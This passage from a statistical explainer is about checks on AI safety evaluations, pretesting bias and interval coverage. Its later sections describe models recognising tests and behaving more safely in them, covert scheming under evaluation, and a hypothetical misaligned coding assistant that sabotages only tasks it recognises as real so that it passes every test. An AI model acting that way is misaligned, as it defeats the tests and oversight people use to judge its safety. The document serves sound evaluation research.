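| 2 | 48% | 2.41 | 31% |
| 3 | 15% | 3.78 | 2% |

A pass reduces the spread of the estimates, which raises coverage when the bias is small, but it also adds to the bias, which lowers coverage. In this model, the two effects cancel when the gap widens by about half a standard error per period. If the gap widens more slowly, an interval is slightly more reliable after a pass, even though the assumption is false.

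AI developers can run into the same problem when two comparisons share a baseline model. Suppose the invented developer wants to know whether a new safety training method reduces failures. Three successive versions of a model have true failure rates of 3.5%, 2.5% and 1.5%, and only the third was trained with the method. The method has no effect, and failure rates are falling by one percentage point per version for other reasons.

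The developer tests each version on its own 2,000 prompts and credits the method with the drop from the second version to the third. The developer first checks that there was no significant drop from the first version to the second. This check passes slightly more than half the time, and when it does, the drop credited to the method averages about 1.2 points instead of 1.0. In those cases, the second version tends to have tested unusually badly, which makes the earlier drop look smaller and the later one larger.

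### How much larger is the bias in real studies?

Roth studied this using 12 papers from three economics journals. The papers' designs differed in the number of periods and the correlations between the estimates. For each paper, he calculated what would happen if the true effect were distorted by a steady trend that the paper's own tests would miss half the time.

The bias in the estimated average effect over all periods after treatment was larger after a pass in 10 of the 12 papers, but more than 20% larger in only two. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille conclude from these figures that pretesting is rarely very harmful in such studies when the assumption is false. They add that the test still stops the analyst in the other half of cases, which can reduce bias further if the analyst then uses a better estimate.

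Their reading is fair for the average effect, but the results for the first period after treatment are less reassuring. In nine papers, the bias in that period was 25% to 103% larger after a pass. The trend has had little time to add bias by then, so the extra bias from the pass is relatively large. The trend adds more bias in later periods, but the extra bias from the pass does not necessarily grow with it.

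The effect of a pass on intervals also varied between papers. In the worst case, a 2017 paper by Deryugina, the share of intervals that missed the true average effect rose from 49% to 75% after a pass. For a 2014 paper by Bosch and Campos-Vazquez, the share fell from 49% to 28%.

Roth proves that passing the check must increase the bias if the trend always runs in one direction and the errors are equally noisy and independent across periods. These conditions rarely hold exactly, which is why passing reduced the bias in two or three of the papers.

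In most of the 12 papers, the original bias mattered more than a 10% or 15% increase in it. Roth found that a trend the tests would catch 80% of the time, and so miss 20% of the time, often produced a bias about as large as the effect the paper reported.

### When a pass makes the bias smaller

In the running example, the estimate and the check err in the same direction. Suppose the model fails on 2% of test prompts but 4% of deployment prompts. A then underestimates the deployment rate by two points, and D, which is A − B, is two points below the value of zero expected in the check.

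About a quarter of such evaluations pass. In most of them, B is too low, but A also tends to be slightly high, because a high A brings D closer to zero. D averages −2.0 points across all evaluations and −0.8 points among those that pass. Most of this 1.2-point difference comes from B, which is much noisier than A. A contributes 11% of D's variance, so it accounts for 11% of the difference, or 0.13 points.

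The formula gives the same answer. Overall, A is too low by 6.4 of its standard errors, and ρ is 0.34, which is lower than before because B is noisier at a 4% failure rate. D averages −2.15 standard errors overall and −0.88 after a pass, a difference of 1.27. The bias in A after a pass is therefore −6.4 + 0.34 × 1.27, or about −6.0 of A's standard errors, which is 1.9 points.

A pass reduces the understatement from 2.0 percentage points to 1.9. The published A averages 2.1%, with an upper bound of about 2.7%, far below the true 4%. The bound would reach 4% only if the developer counted 67 failures when 40 are expected, which almost never happens.

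A pass cannot remove much more of the gap than this. At best, it could move the average of D to zero, and A would then move by ρ² of the gap, which is 11% here and would be 20% even with the original example's ρ of 0.45.

The next table shows several deployment rates, with the test rate still at 2% and A's standard error held at 0.31 points.

| True deployment rate | Average understatement, all evaluations | Average understatement after a pass | Coverage of 95% interval, all evaluations | Coverage after a pass |
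|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 0 | 0 | 95% | 95.6% |
| 2.5% | 0.50 points | 0.47 points | 64% | 68% |
| 3.0% | 1.00 points | 0.94 points | 11% | 14% |
| 4.0% | 2.00 points | 1.87 points | about 0% | about 0% |

Coverage is higher after a pass than across all evaluations until both are practically zero. In their 2026 revision, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille show more generally that, under conditions they specify, intervals contain the truth more often after a pass even though the tested assumption is false.

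Publishing only after a pass therefore doesn't make A's interval less reliable than publishing every time. This helps the developer little, because an interval that contains the true rate 14% of the time is hardly more useful than one that contains it 11% of the time.

Whether a pass increases or reduces the bias depends on the study's design, not its subject. People often enrol in job training just after their earnings have dipped, and their earnings would have partly recovered anyway. If a researcher measures both the earlier change and the later one from the period of the dip, both comparisons are too high. A pass then reduces the bias, although the arithmetic is the same as in Roth's model. Likewise, if the second of the developer's three model versions happened to be truly worse than the other two, a pass would reduce the credit that the new training method wrongly receives.

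### Can a check help overall even if it makes each biased result worse?

So far, we have assumed that every evaluation has the same violation. In practice, some evaluations are sound and others are not, and a check rejects more of the unsound ones. The benefit of rejecting them can outweigh any increase in the bias of the unsound evaluations that pass.

Roth calculates the bias for his three-period model. Suppose the gap widens by three standard errors per period in half of all studies and not at all in the other half. If researchers publish every study, the average bias is 1.5 standard errors. If they publish only studies that pass the check, the average bias among the biased studies rises from 3 to 3.8. But those make up only about 14% of published studies, so the average bias across all published studies falls to about 0.5.

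The check doesn't help if the violation is small. When the gap widens by one standard error in half of the studies, most of those studies still pass, and the average bias rises slightly, from 0.50 to 0.54. The check can also increase the average bias when violations are larger, if nearly all studies are biased. With a violation of three standard errors, this happens when more than about 95% of studies are biased.

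A check can reduce the overall share of wrong results while increasing it in every group of studies. Imagine two research teams that use Roth's design and face the same widening gap. The second team has nine times as much data, so the widening is one standard error for the first team and three for the second. If both teams publish everything, 17% of the first team's intervals miss the truth, as do 85% of the second team's. If the teams run equal numbers of studies, 51% of all their intervals miss.

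If the teams publish only after a pass, the miss rates rise to 20% for the first team and 98% for the second. But the check stops most of the second team's studies and few of the first team's, so most published studies come from the first team, and only 32% of all published intervals miss.

This may help explain a result from September 2026. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) simulated studies of the kind common in information systems research. The treatment had no effect, but the treated group drifted away from the comparison group by 0.10 standard deviations per period. A test with a nominal 5% false positive rate found an effect in 71.7% of all simulated studies, and in 24.9% of those that had passed a check for earlier trends.

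Ghose Chowdhury attributes the remaining false positives to selection, in which the noise that hides the earlier trend also distorts the later estimate. But in Roth's model, selection makes false positives more common after a pass, so it can't explain why they fell by two-thirds. The simulations covered several sample sizes, and the two percentages appear to be averages across them. If so, the check would have removed mainly the large studies, where the drift was easiest to detect and most likely to produce a false positive.

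Whatever the cause, the check removed a large share of the false positives but still left a rate five times the nominal one. Ghose Chowdhury concludes that a pass/fail rule protects much less than it seems to, and recommends publishing the estimate whether or not the check passes, with an analysis of how sensitive the estimate is to the assumption. That advice doesn't follow from the two percentages alone, since publishing every estimate without such an analysis would have been much worse.

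### When only the standard error is wrong

An assumption can also fail in a way that leaves the estimate right on average but makes its standard error too small. Ferman (2019), in *Inference in Differences-in-Differences*, studies this for economic comparisons between regions. A shock to a whole state affects all its local areas together, so a researcher who treats the areas as independent will mistake the shock for strong evidence of an effect.

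To see how serious this is, he assigned imaginary treatments to whole states in US survey data and tested whether they had an effect, so any effect he found was false. A test at the 5% level found one about 7% of the time when the years were consecutive, and in some cases more than 20% of the time when they were further apart.

A researcher can check whether the standard errors are too small by running the same comparison on two periods before the treatment. If they are, this comparison will also come out significant too often. Ferman proves that when such a check misses the problem, it doesn't add bias to the main estimate or increase its variance. The check statistic is more spread out than the researcher believes but still centred on zero, so its positive and negative errors cancel among the checks that pass.

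His simulations support this. In one setting, a nominal 5% test wrongly found an effect 17% of the time. Among the 83% of studies that passed one check, the rate was 14% to 16%. With eight checks, it fell to 8% to 15%, but only 16% to 35% of studies passed. In a worse setting, where the error rate was 46%, about half of the studies passed a single check, and roughly 42% to 48% of those still gave a false positive. The check did no real harm in either setting, but false positives remained too common for the results to be trustworthy.

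An interval based on too small a standard error is a narrower strip than intended, so its coverage is below 95%. The Gaussian correlation inequality also applies to this narrower strip, so a symmetric convex check can't reduce coverage further if the errors are normal and centred on zero.

Related prompts can cause the same problem for an AI developer. Suppose that all the failure rates in the running example are 2% and that the prompts come in groups, which makes the true standard errors of A and B twice what the usual formula gives. The "95%" interval then contains the true rate only 67% of the time overall, and about 71% of the time when the evaluation passes the check. The check has some power to detect the problem, but only a third of these evaluations fail it.

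Ferman's result assumes that the shocks before and after the treatment are similar. A check over a short period can easily miss shocks that build up over a longer one, so he advises researchers to keep the period they study short even if the check passes. A developer runs the equivalent risk if its check compares two sets of unrelated prompts but its published estimate comes from a set with many related ones.

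### Why older studies reached more discouraging conclusions

Much of the pessimism about pretesting comes from work on choosing between models. In papers from 2005 and 2006, Hannes Leeb and Benedikt Pötscher studied inference after such a choice. In the simple case that de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille describe, a researcher uses a test to choose between a smaller model and one with extra variables.

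The negative results arise when the larger model is true but the extra variables have only small effects. Statisticians model such small violations as local alternatives, which shrink as the sample grows so that they stay about the same size relative to the standard error. Studying a violation of fixed size would be less informative, because with enough data the test would always detect it.

In the running example, 100 times as many prompts of both kinds would reduce the standard error of D to 0.07 points, and the check would practically always reject a one-point gap. But a gap of 0.14 points would pass about half the time. That gap is more than four of A's new standard errors, so the published upper bound would almost always be too low.

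No sample is therefore large enough to rule out a harmful violation, if "harmful" means that the interval misses the true value. But the error shrinks as the sample grows. In this case the bound would be too low by less than 0.1 points, which may not matter to anyone deciding whether to release the model. The negative results are a good reason not to trust the 95% figure, but they don't imply the estimate is far from the truth.

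The other feature of these studies is that the analyst always reports something. If the developer in the running example switches to B and its interval after a failed check, coverage across all evaluations depends on the gap as follows:

| True deployment rate | Coverage when the developer switches to B after a failure |
|---|---|
| 2.0% | 93% |
| 2.5% | 69% |
| 3.0% | 40% |
| 4.0% | 73% |
| 5.0% | 92% |

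Coverage is lowest for gaps of moderate size, because a small gap barely lowers it and the check usually rejects A when the gap is large. At a gap of 3%, A's interval misses the true value most of the time, but A still passes the check in about two-thirds of evaluations.

Even when the two rates are equal, switching to B after a failed check lowers coverage to 93%. The check then fails only by chance, usually because B is far from the true rate, so B's interval contains the true rate in only about 42% of those cases. A developer who reports nothing after a failure avoids this loss of coverage, which is why de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's guarantee can hold for that developer but fail for one who switches to B.

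With a Hausman test, analysts make this kind of switch, from a precise estimate to a more robust one if the test rejects. In 2010, Patrik Guggenberger studied how the switch affects hypothesis tests, and Kabaila and colleagues later studied how it affects confidence intervals.

In the air-fare data, the size of the violation is hard to estimate. Kabaila and colleagues tried calculating coverage from an estimate of it, but the results often differed greatly from the true coverage. They could estimate the other unknown, the ratio between two kinds of random variation, much more reliably. They therefore reported the lowest coverage that a violation of any size could produce, and concluded that analysts should not use the interval from this two-stage procedure.

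In the idealised version with known variances, ρ is zero, so selecting on a pass doesn't change the bias of the precise estimate. The estimate's interval misses the true value because the assumption is false and the test didn't detect it. An analyst who skipped the test and always used the precise estimate would have the same bias, and would report the biased estimate more often.

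## How much does a pass show when a check sees only part of the problem?

A pass is evidence for the assumption only if the check would be more likely to reject if the assumption were false. Coverage doesn't depend on whether the check meets this condition. For example, comparing two batches of test prompts from the same source does no harm if the assumption is true, but the developer can't learn from a pass whether the assumption is true.

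### How likely is the check to catch a doubled risk?

Suppose the invented model fails on 2% of test prompts and 4% of deployment prompts. The example has so far used a fixed cut-off of 1.37 points, which is 1.96 standard errors when both rates are 2%. A real developer doesn't know the true rates, so they can't set this cut-off and have to estimate the standard error of D from the data. With more failures among the replayed prompts, that standard error is about 0.93 points and the cut-off is about 1.82. D averages −2 points, just past the cut-off, so the check rejects about 58% of the time, compared with about 75% for the fixed cut-off.

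For 90% power, D has to average 3.24 standard errors from zero. That is 1.96 to reach the cut-off plus 1.28 so that only a tenth of results fall short of it. The standard error of D can therefore be at most 0.62 points. A contributes 0.31 points, and the squares of the standard errors add, so B can contribute at most 0.53 points. Getting B's standard error that low takes about 1,360 replayed prompts instead of 500.

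Smaller gaps are much harder to detect. At a deployment rate of 3%, the check with 500 replayed prompts rejects only 23% of the time. No number of replayed prompts could raise this rejection rate to 90%, because the error in A alone limits it to about 89%.

A check also needs much larger samples when failures are rare. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, the developer would need about 1,500 of each to detect a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4% with 90% power, and about 15,700 of each to detect a rise from 0.2% to 0.4%.

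### How likely is the violation after a pass?

How much a pass shows depends on the check's power and on how likely the violation was beforehand, which Bayes' rule combines. Suppose the developer, based on experience with earlier models, thinks there is a 30% chance that the deployment rate is 4%, which would be a violation, and a 70% chance that it is 2%. In 1,000 such evaluations, 300 have the violation, and about 127 of those pass. Of the 700 without it, 665 pass. The violation is therefore present in 127 of the 792 passes, or 16%.

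The table shows how this result changes with the size of the violation and the number of replayed prompts. The prior chance of the violation is 30% in every row.

| Deployment rate if the assumption is false | Replayed prompts | Chance that the check rejects it | Chance of the violation after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 500 | 23% | 26% |
| 4% | 500 | 58% | 16% |
| 5% | 500 | 83% | 7% |
| 4% | 1,360 | 90% | 4% |
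| Any, if the check has no power | Any | 5% | 30% |

With 500 replayed prompts, a rejection from this check is much more informative than a pass. A pass multiplies the odds of a 4% deployment rate by 0.45, whatever the odds were before. A rejection multiplies them by 11.5, which would raise a 30% chance to 83%.

The prior is a judgement, and people can reasonably disagree about it. After the same pass, a 5% prior probability of the violation would fall to about 2%, and an 80% prior would fall to 64%.

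### Problems that more prompts cannot reveal

A larger sample helps only if the violation shifts D. Suppose the model's true failure rate is 4% on both kinds of prompt, but the automated grader misses half of the failures. A and B then both average 2%, and D averages zero. The check rejects 5% of the time, whether the developer replays 500 prompts or 500,000. A way for the assumptions to be false that the check statistic cannot detect, like this one, is called a blind direction.

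A problem that a check can't detect limits how much a pass can reassure us. Suppose the 30% prior probability of a problem is split equally between a 4% deployment rate that the replayed prompts can reveal and a faulty grader that they can't. After a pass, the chance of either problem is about 24%. With unlimited prompts of both kinds, it would still be about 18%.

A different check can sometimes detect errors in the direction that the first check misses. For example, human re-grading would reveal the failures the grader missed if it included responses the grader had accepted. Consistency checks, by contrast, miss errors that stay the same across versions of an input. A system that made the same wrong decision for every version of a patient's record would pass RISED's encoding check perfectly, and a language model that gave the same wrong answer to every paraphrase of a question would pass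 a paraphrasing check.

Other assumptions, such as that future use will resemble past use, have no consequences that anyone can test before release. If a fifth of future prompts asked for something new and the model failed on 12% of those, the overall failure rate in deployment would be 4%, even if the rate on familiar prompts stayed at 2%. The developer can write prompts for the new uses it expects, but then it has to assume it guessed those uses correctly.

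Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why more data of the same kind doesn't settle such questions. Correct answers on a legal benchmark might show that a model is good at legal reasoning, or only that it can answer questions that come with the relevant text. The two explanations lead to different predictions about a task that requires finding current law, but correct answers to any question chosen by the benchmark's rule would fit both. Reynolds cites vendors who pointed to the design of their legal-research tools when advertising them as free of hallucinations. A preregistered evaluation later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

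### Does the check respond to the errors that bias the estimate?

Passing a specification test often doesn't show that an estimate is unbiased, at least for efficient estimates, the kind economists consider best. In *On the Informativeness of Specification Tests for Estimator Validity*, Sueishi (2026) proves that the small violations such a test can detect are different from those that bias an efficient estimate.

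The failure rate pooled over all 2,500 prompts, 80% of them test prompts and 20% replayed prompts, illustrates the reasoning. This estimate is efficient if both kinds of prompt have the same failure rate. Suppose the true failure rate in deployment is 2%, but both measurements could be off.

If both are one point too high, the pooled rate is also one point too high, but D still averages zero. The estimate usually passes because the data look exactly like those from a model with a 3% failure rate. Now suppose the test prompts give 1.5% and the replayed prompts 4%. The errors cancel in the pooled rate, which averages the correct 2%, but D averages −2.5 points, so the check rejects about 78% of the time.

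Any pair of errors is a combination of these two patterns. Sueishi shows that small violations split in a similar way in a broad class of models. One part looks like a different value of the quantity being estimated, and only this part can bias the efficient estimate. No value of that quantity could explain the other part, which is the only part that can make a well-behaved test reject more often than its stated level.

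Sueishi's simulations show how large the mismatch can be. In one, both instruments in a two-instrument study affected the outcome directly, which violates an assumption of the instrumental-variable method. The two distortions were equal, so both instruments gave the same wrong answer. A standard test of their compatibility rejected in 5.7% of 1,000 runs, yet none of the 95% intervals contained the true value. In another simulation, the test rejected 99.1% of the time, although 94.4% of the intervals contained the true value.

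In the earlier Bayesian calculation, a pass lowered the chance of a violation from 30% to 16% because the calculation assumed that B is right on average, so any true gap between A and B had to come from an error in A. Sueishi accepts that a test can be informative under this kind of assumption. But the data cannot confirm the assumption, and researchers often leave it unstated.

The result is also limited to efficient estimates. A is not efficient, so an error that shifts D can also bias A. The proof covers violations of about the same size as the random error, although the simulations show the same pattern with fixed violations. Sueishi adds that the tests are not "completely useless", because detectable and undetectable problems may tend to occur together. Even then, a larger test statistic wouldn't mean a larger bias.

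### What if the model recognises both sets of prompts as tests?

The developer's check can miss that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, because D depends on the difference in recognition between the test prompts and the replayed prompts. Suppose the invented model fails on 4% of prompts in deployment but on 2% when it recognises a test. If it recognises every prompt in both sets, A and B both average 2%, and D averages zero. If it recognises every test prompt but only half of the replayed prompts, B averages 3%, and the check rejects 23% of the time.

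Current models can often tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both kinds. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

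Replaying real conversations may not fully hide the difference between a test and real use. Li and colleagues found that conversations written by Claude models looked more like real use to every judging model than those written by GPT or Gemini models. This pattern persisted when they removed up to nine messages from the end of a conversation and had the judging model rewrite them. A replay based on an older model's conversations could therefore contain traces of that model. In OpenAI's studies, replayed chats looked no more like tests than real ones did, but models showed more signs of recognizing replayed coding tasks as tests.

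A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so researchers also look for recognition in what models write and in their internal activity. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs of recognition on about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming tasks, 16% of those in a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test and deployment prompts in all six models it examined.

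Written signs are easier to collect, but a model can recognise a test without giving any, as the International Network warned. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the language model Beam mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in deployment. The rates were similar except in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

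### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model's belief that it is being tested can make its responses safer, but the size of the effect varies widely. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) began models' reasoning with a statement that they were being evaluated. The share of safe responses rose by an average of 33 percentage points across 17 models, and for QwQ-32B it rose from 9% to 98%. Most of the models were open-weight and are now old. The experiment doesn't show how often models form this belief on their own, and the inserted statement may have worked partly as a hint to refuse.

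Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a similar experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research on models trained not to scheme. Covert misbehaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less common when they introduced such reasoning. At least part of the measured improvement from the training may therefore have come from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

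Other studies found weaker or less consistent effects. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' behaviour hardly changes when they say they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which altering models' test awareness changed their behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. It also cites Deckenbach and colleagues, who suggest that what models learn about evaluations during training may make them behave more safely even if they never mention a test. If so, comparing only the runs in which the model showed no visible sign of recognising the test, as OpenAI did for Astra, would not remove the effect.

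Developers can also try to remove a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* proposes this, along with making tests more realistic and limiting what models learn about evaluations in training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This kind of check could detect a problem that D misses, but it requires access to the model's internals, and success on a model trained for the experiment doesn't show how well it works on others.

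### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the change in behaviour directly, whatever causes it. Their Evaluation Differential is

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is the rate of some behaviour in test-like contexts and P_D is its rate on the same tasks in contexts that resemble ordinary use. For the invented model that recognises every test, ED is 2% − 4%, or −2 points.

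The differential shows which safety claims are at risk. In one of their examples, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer claims it would scheme in at most 10% of deployment cases. An ED of −20 points, which they assume for illustration, would make the deployment rate 25% and the claim false.

Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that a single score averaged over both contexts cannot reveal the differential. One model might show a behaviour every time in tests and never in ordinary use, while another shows it half the time in both, and each would average 50%. The invented developer avoids this problem by measuring A and B separately. D estimates ED if the model treats replayed prompts as ordinary use, but D cannot show whether the model does so.

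Their audit procedure therefore requires the auditor to justify the choice of deployment-like context. If no convincing context exists, the differential is "undetermined". This may be the case for a competitive benchmark or an invented attack scenario that occurs only as a test. They are equally cautious about Anthropic's findings on internal recognition, because nobody had measured how the models' behaviour differed between matched test and deployment contexts.

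Some claims hold even if a model behaves very differently in tests than in deployment. If a model does something harmful in a test, it is capable of doing it. If the test makes a failure more likely than ordinary use does, the true failure rate in the test is an upper limit on the rate in deployment.

### METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods

A developer's overall risk assessment can also lack the power to detect problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued, partly from its alignment assessment, that undetected severe misalignment was unlikely. Its listed limitations include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

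In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

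This position is consistent. If a method would probably give a low risk estimate whether the risk was low or high, its result barely changes the odds that the risk is low. The conclusion can still be right, but it needs other support, and support from limited capabilities weakens as models improve. The review is also limited, since Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

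### When do imperfect checks filter out the worst evaluations?

A check can be useful without catching every problem. The developer's check rejects 23% of evaluations when the deployment rate is 3%, 58% when it is 4% and 95% when it is 6%. A remains biased in the unsound evaluations that pass, but few of the worst evaluations pass.

Suppose 70% of evaluations are sound and have a deployment rate of 2%, while the remaining 30% are split equally among rates of 3%, 4% and 6%. The average deployment rate is 2.7% across all evaluations and 2.2% across those that pass and are published. Fewer than 1% of the published evaluations have a 6% rate.

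This benefit depends on larger problems producing larger values of D. Suppose the models with a 6% rate recognise both sets of prompts as tests and fail on only 2% of each, so that they pass 95% of the time, as the sound models do. The average deployment rate then falls only from 2.7% to 2.6%, and the share of models with a 6% rate rises from 10% to nearly 11%, because the check removes some of the less risky models instead.

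*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a more extreme case, in which a misaligned AI chooses its behaviour to pass. A company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and deploys it for 10,000 tasks only if no test reveals deliberately insecure code. Before testing, the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If a misaligned assistant always sabotaged 1% of tasks at random, passing all 1,000 tests would reduce the odds that the assistant is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000.

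A strategic assistant would adjust its rate of sabotage to how well it can recognise tests, instead of keeping to a fixed 1%. If it can always recognise a test, it behaves well in all 1,000, so passing leaves the probability of misalignment at 50%. If it cannot tell tests from deployment, and gains nothing from doing honest work, its best strategy is to sabotage about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing, so a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment to 27%. In this case, testing also limits the harm from an assistant that passes, which would sabotage about ten of the 10,000 real tasks, compared with 100 at the fixed rate.

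Both benefits can disappear if the assistant can recognize some real tasks by a sign that never appears in tests, such as a detail no evaluator could fake. If such signs are common enough, the assistant's best strategy can be to sabotage only the tasks that contain one and behave well whenever it can't tell whether a task is real. It would then pass every test, and more tests would not improve the chance of catching it.

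## Which ways of reporting avoid or correct the problem?

Several methods keep an interval's coverage at the stated level after a pass, but most of them don't correct for a violation that the checks missed. Protecting against one requires a wider bound or data closer to deployment. For the invented developer, an undetected violation is a much larger danger than the effect of reporting only after a pass. All the methods below assume that the model responds to replayed prompts as it would in deployment, so none of them helps if the model recognises those prompts as tests.

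### Separate data for the check and the estimate

The developer can make coverage exact by splitting the test prompts at random, using one half for the check and the other for the risk estimate. Geneticists similarly search for promising locations in the genome in one group of people and confirm them in another, an example from *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2017).

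Splitting the data makes the interval about 40% wider and lowers the check's chance of detecting a doubled deployment rate from 58% to 53%. Fithian and colleagues show that splitting is wasteful under fairly general conditions. The analyst uses the check's half of the data only to decide whether the model passes, then discards the rest of the information in that half.

One advantage of splitting over more data-efficient methods is that nobody has to write down the rule for passing. A reviewer can read transcripts from the first half and refuse publication for any reason, and the interval from the second half remains valid. The two halves must be independent, so each group of related prompts must go entirely into one half.

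The method does nothing about bias. If the deployment rate is 4%, an estimate from the second half still averages 2% after a pass.

### Subtracting what the check explains

Residualisation removes the connection between the estimate and the check without discarding data. Sarfati and Vilfort propose it for any estimate and check whose errors are jointly normal in large samples. The analyst needs the estimate, the check statistic, and their variances and covariance, and computes

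corrected estimate = A − λD, where λ = Cov(A, D) / Var(D)

In the running example, λ = 0.098/0.49 = 0.2. Since D = A − B, the corrected estimate is 0.8A + 0.2B. This is the pooled failure rate from the earlier discussion of efficient estimates, and its standard error is 0.28 points instead of 0.31.

The remainder after the subtraction is uncorrelated with D, and therefore independent of it if the errors are jointly normal. Any fixed rule that depends only on D therefore leaves coverage at 95%, whether the cut-off is strict or lenient, one-sided or two-sided. If the developer published only when A was no higher than B, the ordinary upper bound would be too low in 8.4% of published evaluations, and the corrected bound in 5%. The method does not protect coverage in this way against a release gate, because a gate depends on A itself.

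Sarfati and Vilfort tried this on the experiment with the Indian leaf-plate workers. By chance, the workers who received early wages had slightly unfavourable characteristics at the start. Correcting for that raised the estimated effect on output from 0.109 to 0.122 standard deviations. It also lowered the standard error from 0.0465 to 0.0445, about as much as adding 10% more workers would have.

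They call the method a "free lunch", partly because it also minimises the worst bias that any small violation of a given size could cause, among all corrections that subtract a multiple of the check. That is a statement about the worst case, and a particular violation can do more harm after the correction than before. In the running example the correction helps a little. With a deployment rate of 4%, the bias falls from 2.0 points to 1.6, and the upper bound averages 2.9%. (If the developer estimated λ from data with that many replayed failures, B would get less weight and the bias would fall only to about 1.8.)

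In Roth's three-period study, where λ is 0.5, the correction increases the bias. If the gap between the groups widens by two standard errors per period, the estimate is 2 standard errors too high and the check statistic averages −2, so the corrected estimate is 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 standard errors too high. Publishing the ordinary estimate after a pass gives a smaller bias of 2.41. Residualisation does worse because it in effect treats every study as if its check statistic were exactly zero, which is the extreme form of selecting on a pass. Sarfati and Vilfort acknowledge that their worst-case result no longer holds if the researcher knows that the assumption can fail only in certain ways, such as by a steady trend. Before using the method, a developer should work out whether the violation it fears pushes the estimate and the check in the same direction.

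### Checks that depend on random draws

Cavaliere, Fanelli and Georgiev make the check independent of the estimate by changing the check rather than the estimate. Their *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* examine whether an estimate's error follows a bell curve. The bootstrap draws new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and recomputes the estimate for each one. If the usual assumptions hold, the recomputed values also follow a bell curve once standardised. The test multiplies the largest gap between the distribution of these standardised values and the bell curve by √m, where m is the number of new samples.

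That gap comes from the randomness of having only m draws, which shrinks like 1/√m, and from any real departure from the bell curve, which typically shrinks like 1/√n for n observations when the assumptions hold. Multiplying by √m keeps the randomness at a constant size and makes the real departure of order √(m/n). If m is small compared with n, almost all that remains is the randomness of the draws, which is unrelated to whether the estimate is too high or too low. When the assumptions fail, the real departure doesn't shrink, so the test statistic grows with m and the test rejects.

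The usual practice is to take as many bootstrap draws as the computer can manage. Here that would defeat the purpose, as the simulations show. They use instrumental variables, where a weak instrument makes the bell curve a bad approximation. These are the results for 200 observations:

| Bootstrap draws | Check rejects a sound study | Check rejects a study with a weak instrument | False positives of the main test in sound studies that pass |
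|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5.2% | 37.4% | 5.3% |
| 40 | 5.6% | 62.8% | 5.4% |
| 200 | 10.4% | 93.4% | 5.4% |

Without any check, the main test had a false positive rate of 5.3%, so passing the check made practically no difference to that rate. The drawback, shown in the third column, is that with 14 draws the check misses nearly two-thirds of the weak instruments, and with 200 it rejects twice as many sound studies as it should.

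The test's result also depends on the random draws, so a second set from the same data can give a different p-value. A developer who dislikes the first result could draw again. Fixing the random seed in advance would prevent this. For the hypothetical developer, the test would be useful mainly when failures are rare and the normal approximation is in doubt. It cannot be used to check whether test prompts resemble deployment prompts.

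### Intervals that allow for the selection

Another approach is to recalculate the interval to account for how the published results were selected. Fithian and colleagues give a simple case, in which scientists test an effect only if its measured value is more than one standard error from zero. When a tested effect is truly zero, the usual cut-off of 1.96 gives a false positive 16% of the time. Raising the cut-off to 2.41 restores the intended 5%.

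In the developer's check, with B at 2.6%, the evaluation passes only if A lies between about 1.2% and 4.0%. Among evaluations that pass, A therefore follows a normal distribution truncated at those two points. The corrected interval contains every true rate for which the observed A would not fall in the lowest or highest 2.5% of passing values. With A at 2.1%, this interval runs from 1.45% to 2.71%, compared with 1.49% to 2.71% for the ordinary interval.

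The corrected interval has 95% coverage of the failure rate on test prompts, whether or not the two failure rates are equal. It is wider than the ordinary interval, which is conservative only if they are equal. If deployment is twice as risky as the test prompts, both intervals miss the deployment failure rate. The corrections that Roth proposed in 2018 for studies that pass a check for earlier trends have the same limitation, since the quantity they estimate still includes the trend.

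How much wider the conditional interval is than the ordinary one depends on how close the result came to failing. Suppose A is 2.9% and B is 1.6%, so that D is 1.3 points, just inside the cut-off of 1.37. The ordinary interval runs from 2.3% to 3.5%. The conditional interval, with the standard errors held fixed, runs from 2.4% to about 7.9%. If the true test rate were very high, the few evaluations that passed would cluster just inside the cut-off, where this one is, so we can't rule out such rates from this result.

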